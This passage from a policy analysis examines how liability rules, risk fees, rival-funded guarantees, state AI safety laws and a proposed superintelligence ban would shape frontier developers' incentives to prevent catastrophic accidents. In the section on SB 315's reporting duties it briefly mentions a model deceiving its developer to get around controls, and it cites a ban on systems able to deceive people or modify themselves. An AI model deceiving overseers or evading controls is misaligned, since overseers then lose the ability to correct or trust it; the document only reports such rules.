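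For extinction, such errors could decide whether the developer trains the system. It could barely afford the $110 billion fee for a one-in-a-million chance, and would pay it only if it expected to earn more than that. It could not pay the $1.1 trillion fee for a one-in-100,000 chance. The fee can therefore deter a developer from risking extinction, even though nobody could collect damages afterwards. But Trout points out that governments are judgment-proof against extinction too. For that risk, his programme is effectively a tax, since nobody would receive the promised cover.

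### Spending the money on safety research

Trout would use the fees for public purposes, including safety research. Each developer spends too little on research that its rivals can copy, and quadratic financing is meant to correct this. Developers choose which projects to support, and the government adds more when more of them support the same one. In the standard formula, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl published in 2019, a project's total funding is

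(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one developer's contribution. If five developers give $10 million each, the project receives $250 million, of which $200 million is public money. If one developer gives the whole $50 million, the government adds nothing. Wide support suggests that a project's results would be useful to the whole industry, and the government doesn't have to judge the science itself.

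Developers could also cheat the formula. A developer that secretly divided its $50 million among five front companies would obtain the same $200 million for a project that only it wanted. Two developers could also agree to support each other's favourite projects. Trout says the system would need defences against both. With only a few frontier developers, an auditor could watch all of them, but each false contributor would have a large effect. Developers might also neglect research that could show that their products are dangerous.

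Fees that the government spends on research aren't available to compensate victims. If a fair fee of $8.7 billion came in every year, the government would have to save the fees for a century to cover the $870 billion that the developer couldn't pay. If it spent the fees as they arrived, taxpayers would have to cover the shortfall. The fee would still make developers more careful, whatever the government did with the money.

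### Making rivals pay

Friedman modelled his plan on state insurance guaranty funds, which protect American policyholders when an insurer fails. *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers* (Bohn and Hall, 1999) describes how these funds work for property and casualty insurers. An insurer has to join the fund to get a licence. When a member fails, the fund pays its policyholders, usually up to a limit of $300,000 to $500,000 per claim, and charges the surviving insurers for whatever the failed company's assets don't cover. Nearly all the funds collect only after a failure, much as nuclear operators owe retrospective premiums only after an accident.

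Under shared residual liability, the other frontier developers would pay any damages that the responsible firm could not. Friedman would divide this amount according to each firm's riskiness, using a formula with inputs such as compute, the number of parameters in its models and revenue from AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which guarantees American bank deposits, also uses formulas to decide what each bank pays.

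Because each developer could lose money from the others' accidents, Friedman expects them to watch one another. They might share tools that make AI systems safer, agree to outside audits, or form a mutual insurer that gives better terms to members with stronger precautions. Friedman notes in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that many of the largest American law firms already insure one another through mutuals even though they compete.

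The evidence from guaranty funds is mixed. Most funds charge each insurer according to its share of premiums, so a safe insurer pays as much as a risky one of the same size. Bohn and Hall found that insurers tended to sell unusually large amounts of new cover in the years before they failed, especially cover on which claims arrive late. A struggling insurer can use the new premiums as a loan, and its customers have little reason to object because the fund protects them. Bohn and Hall acknowledge that this doesn't prove the guarantee caused the behaviour.

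Brewer, Mondschean and Strahan (1996), in *The Role of Monitoring in Reducing the Moral Hazard Problem*, also support Friedman, finding that life insurers' investments carried less overall stock market risk in states where taxpayers did not pay for failures. Insurers may watch one another more closely when they bear the cost themselves, though the states could also differ in other ways. In many states, surviving insurers recover much of what they paid through tax credits, which is why critics quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Taxpayers are on the hook if Dodgers owner's insurance companies go under* call the system a public bailout. A law based on Friedman's plan would have to rule out such credits.

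### Would developers really watch one another?

Suppose five developers each have $130 billion to lose and each plans to release a system like the one in the example. After an accident, the responsible developer loses its $130 billion before its rivals pay anything. Friedman calls this an exhaustion threshold. It prevents the developer from becoming less careful at its rivals' expense, but it leaves the developer's own incentive unchanged, because the $2 billion precaution still saves it only $0.65 billion.

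Any improvement must therefore come from the rivals. The precaution would also save each of the four rivals $0.65 billion, or $2.6 billion in total, so together they could pay the developer the extra $1.35 billion it needs. But at least three of them would have to contribute, and each would prefer to let the others pay.

All five could instead agree to take the precaution. Each would spend $2 billion and save about $3.25 billion in expected losses, because accidents would become less likely at all five. But a developer that secretly broke the agreement would keep the $2 billion and add only $0.65 billion to its expected losses. The agreement would therefore need inspections and a penalty large enough to remove the $1.35 billion gain from cheating. Developers would have to open their work to competitors or to an auditor they all trusted.

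Friedman would allow a specific exemption from competition law so that developers could cooperate on safety. They might use their safety meetings to keep newcomers out or to agree not to compete on price. They would also share an interest in defeating lawsuits. Today a developer might welcome evidence that a rival was careless. Under shared liability, that evidence could cost it billions, so it might help with the rival's defence or keep quiet about a near miss. Friedman accepts that his plan would have little effect if courts rarely held developers liable.

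The plan could also be unfair to careful firms. Compute, parameters and revenue mostly measure size, and taking the precaution would change none of them, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one. A start-up with $100 million would risk only that amount, while its richer rivals would have to pay for almost all the harm it might do. Those rivals would want the power to block its releases, and a regulator would have to decide whether their objections were about safety or competition. Basing contributions on audits of firms' precautions would be fairer, but it would require much of the same information as Trout's fee.

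Even if all five developers contributed, they could pay only $650 billion of the $1 trillion, and all five would go bankrupt. Victims would recover 65 cents on the dollar instead of 13. In a $16 trillion disaster, victims would recover about 4 cents. Friedman worries that letting even one developer fail could interrupt valuable safety work or put its technology in worse hands. He therefore considers other triggers, such as a fixed sum, after which rivals would lend the responsible firm money.

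Capping the yearly payments would keep the rivals in business but could delay full compensation by more than a century. Most guaranty funds limit an insurer's contribution to 2% of its premiums each year. If four developers each had revenue equal to Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue and paid 2% of it, they would raise about $5.4 billion a year and need 160 years to pay $870 billion.

### Pricing a loss that has never happened

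Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but AI has not caused a catastrophe, so they lack that record for catastrophic risks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends a federal database of AI incidents modelled on an aviation reporting system. The database could help show how often systems fail and which precautions work, but small incidents might reveal little about a kind of disaster that hasn't happened yet.

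Trout looked at how insurers had priced other rare disasters. In 1981, researchers calculated from nuclear premiums that insurers were allowing for a serious accident about once in 400 years of running a reactor. The latest government-commissioned study had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. The official estimate was 50 times lower, a much larger gap than the error that ruined the fee in the example. But the insurers may not have understood reactors any better, because they also charge extra for uncertainty and profit, which makes their implied estimates look more pessimistic.

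Insurers did well when they knew what kind of event to expect. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, but American cyber insurers paid out about 32 cents in claims for every dollar of premiums that year. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with the coronavirus, while business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Trout concludes that insurers can price dangers they have identified but fail badly with those they haven't thought of. The successes he cites come from policies with limits and exclusions, so they are weak evidence that anyone could price a trillion-dollar loss.

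Terrorism was the costliest failure in his study. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually covered it in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply, and the price of each dollar of coverage for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Certain insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses and pay the first part of any claims, and the federal government pays most of the losses above a threshold. The programme has never had a claim, according to its House sponsor (quoted in Legal Newsline, 2026, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*). The House voted 373 to 15 in June to extend it to 2034. The Senate passed its own extension on September 28 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to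 Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*), but the two versions still differed on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

Under the programme, the Treasury also describes a hypothetical attack in detail each year and asks insurers what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Since 2017, insurers that earn at least $10 million from the relevant policies have had to answer. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI and argues that detailed scenarios would help governments prepare even if the loss estimates were poor. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

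That seems worth the money, but a fee also depends on how likely the harm is, and the Treasury asks only what an attack would cost if it happened. Insurers might agree that the accident in the example would do $1 trillion of harm but have no idea whether its chance was 1% or 0.1%. They also estimate losses on their own policies. As they exclude AI from those policies, their estimates will fall even if the danger doesn't, so the survey would also have to ask about uninsured harm.

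Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, describe a version that would include probabilities. One team would write scenarios, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate how likely each was and how much damage it would do. The separation matters because people who spend months making a disaster sound plausible may overestimate its chances. Repeating the exercise would gradually identify dangers that nobody had imagined, which underwriters could then try to price. A fee based on these estimates could still be too low, even if every estimate was right, because it would leave out any danger that neither team had thought of.

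### What a free government guarantee would do

A government could promise to pay for an AI catastrophe and charge developers nothing. If the developer in the example still had to lose its $130 billion first, the government would compensate victims for the rest, and the precaution would still be worth $0.65 billion to the developer. But if the government paid for everything above $50 billion to keep the developer in business, the precaution would be worth only $0.25 billion to the developer.

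A free guarantee would also displace private insurance that might have made the developer more careful. If it replaced the $270 billion of compulsory insurance that made the precaution just worth buying, the developer would again refuse to buy the precaution. Lenders and customers would also have less reason to ask about safety. Flat-rate deposit insurance had a similar effect in American banking. Bohn and Hall explain that it let even very risky savings and loan associations borrow cheaply, because depositors no longer cared how the money was used. Economists widely regard this insurance as the main cause of a wave of failures that cost taxpayers about $150 billion.

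After an attack, the terrorism programme recovers some of its costs through a surcharge on commercial insurance premiums. This reduces the bill for taxpayers, but policyholders pay the surcharge whether or not they took precautions. A similar surcharge on AI developers would give them little reason to take care unless it depended on how safe each developer was.

Trout argues that governments already cover the largest risks, whether or not a law says so, because they can't convincingly threaten to abandon disaster victims or let an essential industry collapse. Developers that expect a rescue currently get that protection free. A fee based on each developer's risk would make them pay for it in advance, and even a rough fee would discourage some releases whose risks outweighed their benefits.

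## Illinois SB 3444 and the size of the penalties in AI law

Trout would charge developers in advance for the rescue they can expect after a disaster. SB 3444, an Illinois bill of February 2026, would have given them more protection in return for publishing some documents. The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have shielded a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly.

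### What the bill would have covered

A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. A frontier model also had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The text requires harm on that scale even when such a weapon is involved, but some news reports were unclear about this. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), for example, lists the development of such a weapon as a critical harm in itself. If a criminal directed a model through an ordinary cyberattack, the shield would probably not apply, and the developer's liability would depend on existing law however much damage the attack did.

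To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety and security protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report on the model's risks at that time. The protocol had to summarise how the developer tests for critical harms, which results would concern it and how it might respond. The bill set no minimum standard for any of this. A developer could satisfy the section on outside testing by explaining that it used none, and it could redact trade secrets. The protocol also had to describe how the developer would monitor a model that it ran itself, but the developer could skip that monitoring after release without losing the shield.

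The bill offered several ways around these conditions. A developer would not have needed new documents for a model if it expected no material difference from one it had already evaluated. It could instead have relied on a similar protocol of its own and agreed to follow European Union requirements or let a federal agency test its models. It could also have complied with another state's "substantially similar" framework, so a developer that already obeyed California's law might have gained the shield without doing anything new.

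The bill set no fine. A developer that broke the conditions would lose the shield and face ordinary liability. That consequence is serious only if an accident happens and the victims can prove the breach.

### OpenAI's support and the bill's fate

Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for the bill on behalf of OpenAI. Tolomia reports that she argued for a federal framework instead of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements." An OpenAI spokesperson said in April that the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

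The patchwork argument is a reasonable one for having every state require the same safety report, but it doesn't do much to justify the shield, because a developer would still face different liability rules in the other 49 states. The argument about access is stronger if AI systems bring large benefits that their developers can't charge for, since full liability could then keep a worthwhile system off the market. But a developer that can't pay for the worst accidents already ignores part of the danger when it decides what to release.

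Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind does not usually matter in law when it does something highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove with AI. Her comparison holds only if courts treat frontier AI like blasting or other activities that carry strict liability, which is far from certain. If they applied negligence instead, a careful developer would owe nothing even without the bill, so the shield would protect only developers that were careless but not reckless. Weil, who has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it gave near-total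 protection in exchange for a very weak requirement.

In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that OpenAI did not support the "liability safe harbor", and that some people had mistaken its silence on that provision for an endorsement, according to the newsletter Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. This is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier support. The safe harbor was the bill's main provision, and the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI".

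The bill never got out of committee. Its official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), lists three extensions of the committee's deadline. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, and the record listed nothing further by mid-June. Illinois instead passed SB 315, which requires reporting and audits and provides for fines. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed SB 315.

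### What a shield changes when the firm could not pay anyway

If a catastrophe would bankrupt a developer, the only incentive that liability gives the developer is the threat of losing everything. A shield removes that incentive, so it matters even when the developer could not pay for all the harm.

In the invented example, the developer can lose $130 billion and faces a 1% chance of an accident that damages property. A precaution would halve that chance. The table compares strict liability with a shield like SB 3444's, assuming that the developer meets the shield's conditions, no court finds it reckless, and the same law governs every claim. In practice, an Illinois statute might not bind victims who sued over harm in other states.

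| Harm from the accident | Victims recover without the shield | Victims recover with it | Value of the precaution without the shield | Value with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | All of it | All of it | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| $50 billion | All of it | Nothing | $250 million | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | 13% | Nothing | $650 million | Nothing |
| Human extinction | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

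With the shield, the developer facing a trillion-dollar accident would no longer buy the precaution even at $500 million, and the victims would lose the $130 billion they could have collected.

The shield is most clearly harmful in the $50 billion case. The developer could have paid every victim in full, so liability would have given it the right incentive, and there was no judgment-proof problem to justify a different rule. The bill's $1 billion threshold is less than 1% of this developer's assets.

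Such a threshold also weakens a developer's incentive to contain an accident. The developer would owe the full amount for $900 million of property damage but nothing for $1 billion. It would lose the shield if it deliberately let the damage grow, but it might save $900 million if it were merely slow to respond.

Several of the proposed remedies would also stop working. A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, so with a shield the $270 billion of compulsory cover would cost almost nothing and would not reward the developer for taking the precaution. Under Friedman's plan, rivals would have no damages to share. The billion-dollar warning incident used to illustrate Weil's punitive damages would fall just inside the shield. Trout's risk fee would still work, because the government collects it whether or not anyone can sue.

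The exception for recklessness would preserve some incentive to take care but, like the malice requirement for punitive damages, it would favour a developer that had never looked for the danger. The bill required a summary of the tests promised in the protocol, but the developer wrote the protocol and could choose tests that were unlikely to find anything alarming.

A liability shield could be worth granting if developers had to do enough in return. In the example, it would save the developer its entire expected loss of $1.3 billion, a far larger reward than any American AI law offers for compliance. If the law made the $2 billion precaution a condition, the shield would work like the simple negligence rule, with the same $200 billion threshold and the same need for a regulator or court to know which precaution to require. The Price-Anderson Act capped reactor operators' liability and required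 them to provide insurance up to that cap. SB 3444 would have set the cap at zero and required developers to provide documents instead of insurance.

### The largest fines in force

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that leave ordinary liability unchanged and fine developers for breaking safety and reporting duties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that all three define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Their main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

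Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. The Act does not define systemic risk by a number of deaths or a sum of money, so the fine can only be compared with revenue. The last column below uses Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four, about $68 billion.

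| Law | Maximum fine | Share of the $1 billion harm threshold | Share of Anthropic's annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.1% | 0.0015% |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.1%, then 0.3% | 0.0015%, then 0.004% |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.1%, then 0.3% | 0.0015%, then 0.004% |
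| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of turnover or €15 million | No set threshold | 3%, or about $2 billion |

A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. For a developer that just reaches the $500 million revenue threshold, it is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the American fines take the largest share of revenue from the smallest companies they cover.

Legislators had considered larger penalties. Amendments to California's SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reports that New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text of the RAISE Act with SB 53's language.

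The duties that Latham & Watkins list for the three states do not include carrying insurance or posting a bond. Illinois will charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of administering the law, and the fee does not depend on how dangerous their models are.

### Why a fine can be smaller than the harm

These laws punish breaches that an official can find before anyone is hurt, although a fine of 0.1% of the harm would be far too small to substitute for damages. California's penalty clause, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers failing to publish or send a required document, making certain false or misleading statements, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the developer's own safety framework.

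Suppose that obeying a duty costs a firm c, that officials catch a breach with probability q, and that the fine is F. A firm that cares only about money obeys when

qF > c

The fine needed to make a developer file a report does not depend on the harm h. If a report takes $200,000 of staff time and the state would notice a missing report half the time, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $500,000, which is enough to make filing cheaper than not filing. The state can also collect the fine while the developer still has money, so the judgment-proof problem hardly arises.

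The American fines are probably large enough to make developers publish documents, but much too small to make one keep an expensive promise. Suppose the developer's framework commits it to the $2 billion precaution. Breaking that commitment saves $2 billion and adds $0.65 billion to its expected losses, so the expected fine would have to exceed $1.35 billion to change the developer's decision. At $1 million each, California would have to find more than 1,350 violations. The original $10 million maximum would not have changed the decision either.

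Delay can be just as costly. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, a company of Anthropic's size would give up about $130 million by holding it back for a week to finish the tests its framework requires. If the company released the model without finishing them, the fine for a first violation would cost about as much as a 75-minute delay.

The European fine comes much closer to justifying the precaution. A developer with Anthropic's revenue could owe about $2 billion, which would be enough if it expected at least a two-in-three chance of paying the maximum. For OpenAI, with expected revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, the maximum is about $1 billion, which would not be enough even if the fine were certain. Both results assume that skipping the precaution would breach the Act, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks but leaves much of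 the detail to codes of practice. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, which may worry the provider more than the fine.

Another drawback of fining a company for breaking its own framework is that the company can avoid the fine by promising less. A promise to use "appropriate" safeguards is harder to break than a promise to take the $2 billion precaution.

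A breach can cost a developer more than the fine, however. Someone injured later could sue and use the developer's broken promise as evidence of carelessness, putting all of the developer's assets at stake. SB 315 and the RAISE Act don't let private people sue for a breach of the Act itself, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, while California's law doesn't expressly bar such suits. A bar on those suits does not by itself stop an injured person from suing for ordinary negligence.

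Illinois also makes breaches easier to find. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the law. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. Audits raise q in the formula above, but with F at $1 million, even certain detection would not justify an expensive precaution. Publication may matter more, because customers, insurers and plaintiffs' lawyers will be able to read the summary and redacted copy of the report that the developer must release within 30 days.

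The Illinois bill also contained a sanction stronger than its fines. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which legislators later sent to the governor in final form, bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays the fee. Texas used the same kind of condition to make oil producers post bonds. But the Illinois statement mostly records who owns the company and how to reach it, so a reckless developer could file one as easily as a careful one.

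The reporting duties miss many of the accidents that could give warning of a catastrophe. In that version of SB 315, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident without injuries can still count if the model deceived its developer to get around controls and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless it happened in a test designed to provoke such deception. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody as far as is known, so whether it would qualify depends on how a court read the deception clause. California's amendments likewise limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Larger fines would not lead developers to report incidents that the law doesn't require them to report.

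### Washington's preference for existing law

The Trump administration has favoured lawsuits over new safety rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability law would work better than new regulation. President Trump has also said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand.

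On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force warned developers that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It threatened unspecified consequences. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to use against harm by AI agents. Courts have few precedents on how careful a developer must be or how to divide responsibility between the developer and the customer who gave a model its instructions.

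Relying on liability is defensible for harms that a developer can pay for, but it does too little to prevent a trillion-dollar accident. Prosecuting managers personally could add some deterrence, though no PG&E executive faced charges over the Camp Fire.

Some Democrats in Congress want to make the lawsuits easier to win. Grande (2026) reports in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that on October 7 a House Democrat proposed draft legislation to help people harmed by AI systems sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a separate framework for "catastrophic" risks. Republicans control both chambers, and any bill this Congress does not pass before it ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

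If such a law raised plaintiffs' chance of winning from 50% to 100%, the precaution in the invented example would be worth $0.65 billion to the developer instead of $0.325 billion, but the developer would still not spend $2 billion on it. The same change would give the developer the right incentive to prevent a $50 billion accident, the kind of case that SB 3444 would have taken out of the courts.

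## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the case for prohibition

Making lawsuits easier to win would do little to prevent a trillion-dollar accident and nothing to prevent human extinction. On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would instead permanently forbid anyone in the United States to build certain AI systems. It would also pause work on other advanced systems until a new federal department had written rules for them.

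### What the bill would forbid

The bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the ban covers developing, acquiring, deploying and distributing such a system.

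The sponsors narrowed the definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. The definition in an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That might have banned products already on sale, since existing models match people at a broad range of office and programming tasks. The press release of September 23, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead refers to a system that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". A court would still have to decide which domains count, and whether to compare the system with an average adult or a leading expert.

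The temporary pause is defined more precisely and would apply to systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more operations (single calculations). Outside estimates suggest that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that many, so the pause would cover almost any new frontier model. It would start immediately and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

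Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which sounds weaker than a ban. The deception item could matter most in practice. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie on request, so the ban, read literally, would cover far more than superintelligence.

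According to the sponsors' summaries, companies that break the law would face the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains this as forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. Tom's Guide describes the corporate penalties slightly differently, as loss of authorisation to operate and possible forfeiture of the intellectual property and assets involved. People could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The department could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

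The bill was still in committee in early November and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by January 3. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), said the bill was unlikely to pass Congress. The day before the bill's introduction, President Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Sanders and Casar said the bill should be a top priority for Democrats if the party won both chambers in the November elections.

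### Shavell's comparison of lawsuits and rules

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) asked when a society should let victims sue after an accident and when it should set rules beforehand, including prohibitions. His answer depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each approach costs to administer.

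Liability usually makes better use of what firms know than regulation does. A firm generally knows better than an official what its activity earns, how dangerous it is and what it would cost to make safer. If the firm has to pay for all the harm it does, it will use that knowledge, whereas an official with worse information may demand too much care or too little. Frontier developers certainly know more than any government about how they train and guard their models.

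Shavell made an exception for risks that take special effort or expertise to discover. A single firm has too little reason to pay for research that benefits everyone, so a public body may know more. An AI catastrophe looks like this kind of risk, because a developer doesn't learn how likely one is merely by running its business. The threat of punitive damages could even discourage it from finding out.

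A ban also requires less technical knowledge than a safety standard, because officials can justify one by knowing that the activity does more harm than good, without knowing which precautions work. That is easy to judge when the danger is enormous and the benefits are modest. It is harder for superintelligence, because supporters and opponents both expect its effects to be enormous.

The injurer's limited ability to pay is a reason for regulation only when an accident could cost more than the injurer has. Anthropic's cash would cover only about a quarter of the trillion-dollar accident, but it would have to obey a rule beforehand regardless of how much it could pay afterwards. If the worst possible accident would cost $50 billion, Anthropic could pay for it, so this part of Shavell's argument would give no reason to prefer a rule to liability.

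Regulation also has an advantage where victims are unlikely to sue. Shavell was thinking of harms that are spread thinly across many people, take years to appear or are hard to trace. Many AI harms are different. For example, a company that loses money because its AI system deletes its records knows whom to blame. But victims of an attacker who used a downloaded model may never learn which model it was, and after human extinction no one would be alive to bring a lawsuit.

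Liability costs less to administer than inspection, since courts spend money only when someone brings a claim, while inspectors draw salaries even in years without accidents. For frontier AI this difference is probably minor. If the new department cost $1 billion a year and each year stopped one release like the one in the invented example, it would prevent $10 billion of expected harm a year, ten times its budget. People could lose far more than the department's budget by going without useful products.

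These considerations support liability for ordinary AI harm and rules for catastrophes. Shavell thought many dangers required both. He showed in a companion model that a regulator can set a lower minimum standard if firms also face lawsuits. Firms with a lot to lose will take more care than the minimum, so the standard mainly restrains firms with less to lose.

### Punishing the firm before the accident

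A ban can deter a developer that couldn't pay for an accident, because it penalizes the training run whether or not an accident follows. Under strict liability, the developer in the invented example loses its $130 billion only if the accident happens, so at a probability of 1% its expected loss is $1.3 billion. Suppose instead that the law forbids the training run and officials have an even chance of discovering it. If a court could then take everything the developer owns, the expected loss is $65 billion, fifty times as much, because the developer is fifty times as likely to lose the same assets. Officials would need to catch only about one violation in 43 to make the developer give up a system that would earn it $3 billion.

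No court could award damages for human extinction, but a ban can still deter a developer from risking it. If officials find a prohibited training run before it causes harm, a court can fine the developer while it still has money to pay.

Large training runs are hard to hide because they use tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and any of the hundreds of people involved could report them. Some of those people already want a ban. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, both endorsed the bill. Scholz called "an existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the current path. Someone modifying an open-weight model on a few rented computers would be much harder to catch.

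However, the judgment-proof problem returns if the forbidden system is valuable enough. A developer that expected superintelligence to earn it $1 trillion, with an even chance of escaping detection, would expect to gain $500 billion and lose $65 billion. A start-up close to bankruptcy would have almost nothing to lose.

Forced closure would cost the owners of a successful company much more than its cash. Anthropic's market value on December 3 was more than six times its cash. Closure would also prevent a company from going through bankruptcy and then carrying on, as PG&E did. But customers who had done nothing wrong would lose useful products, and the value of the business would be destroyed instead of going to the state or to victims. A government might hesitate to close a developer it considered important to the economy or the military, and a developer that expected this would have less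 to fear.

### What prison adds, and where it stops

Prison can deter people whom fines can't. *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (Shavell, 1985) argues that governments should rely on fines where they are enough, because a fine only moves money from one party to another, whereas prison uses public money and takes years of the prisoner's life. Fines are less likely to be enough when offenders have few assets, stand to gain a lot, can often escape punishment, or might do great harm. An illegal attempt to build superintelligence would meet at least two of these conditions, the large gain and the great harm, and a small start-up might meet all four.

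The threat of prison also falls on different people than a fine does. A fine on the company costs its shareholders money, while the manager who approved the project might lose no more than a job. Under the bill, that manager could be imprisoned for 20 years. Tom's Guide reports that the prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals acting on their own, who violate the law recklessly.

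Prosecutors would probably find it easier to prove a breach of the pause than of the permanent ban. Records of computer use can show that a training run exceeded 10²⁵ operations, but a manager accused of building superintelligence could say she expected the system to fall short of the definition. To convict her, the government would have to show that she knew of a serious risk that it would qualify and went ahead anyway. Because nobody can tell where the definition begins to apply, the threat of 20 years in prison could also deter cautious researchers from legal work.

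A person's lifespan limits how severe a prison sentence can be, just as a company's assets limit how much it can pay in damages. Suppose a chief executive would pay $20 million to avoid each year in prison. A 20-year sentence would then be equivalent to losing $400 million, and a 50% chance of that sentence would be equivalent to losing $200 million. This would deter her if success would add $100 million to the value of her shares, but not if it would add $1 billion, because a 50% chance of $1 billion is worth $500 million. A longer sentence would deter her more only up to the number of years she expects to live. Criminologists have generally found that people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the length of the sentence, so spending money on detection might achieve more than lengthening sentences.

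A maximum sentence that applies too early can also remove a developer's reason to stop. If starting the forbidden training run already brings a 20-year sentence, an executive who has started it faces no further punishment for finishing it and releasing the system. But the bill sets 20 years as an upper limit, so judges could preserve some incentive to stop by giving much shorter sentences to people who do so and report what they have done.

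Some executives may not respond to either threat. An executive who is sure that a rival will build superintelligence anyway, or that her own system will cure most diseases, may decide it is worth risking prison. Physical control over chips and data centres would work better against such a person than any punishment.

### When a ban is worth what it costs

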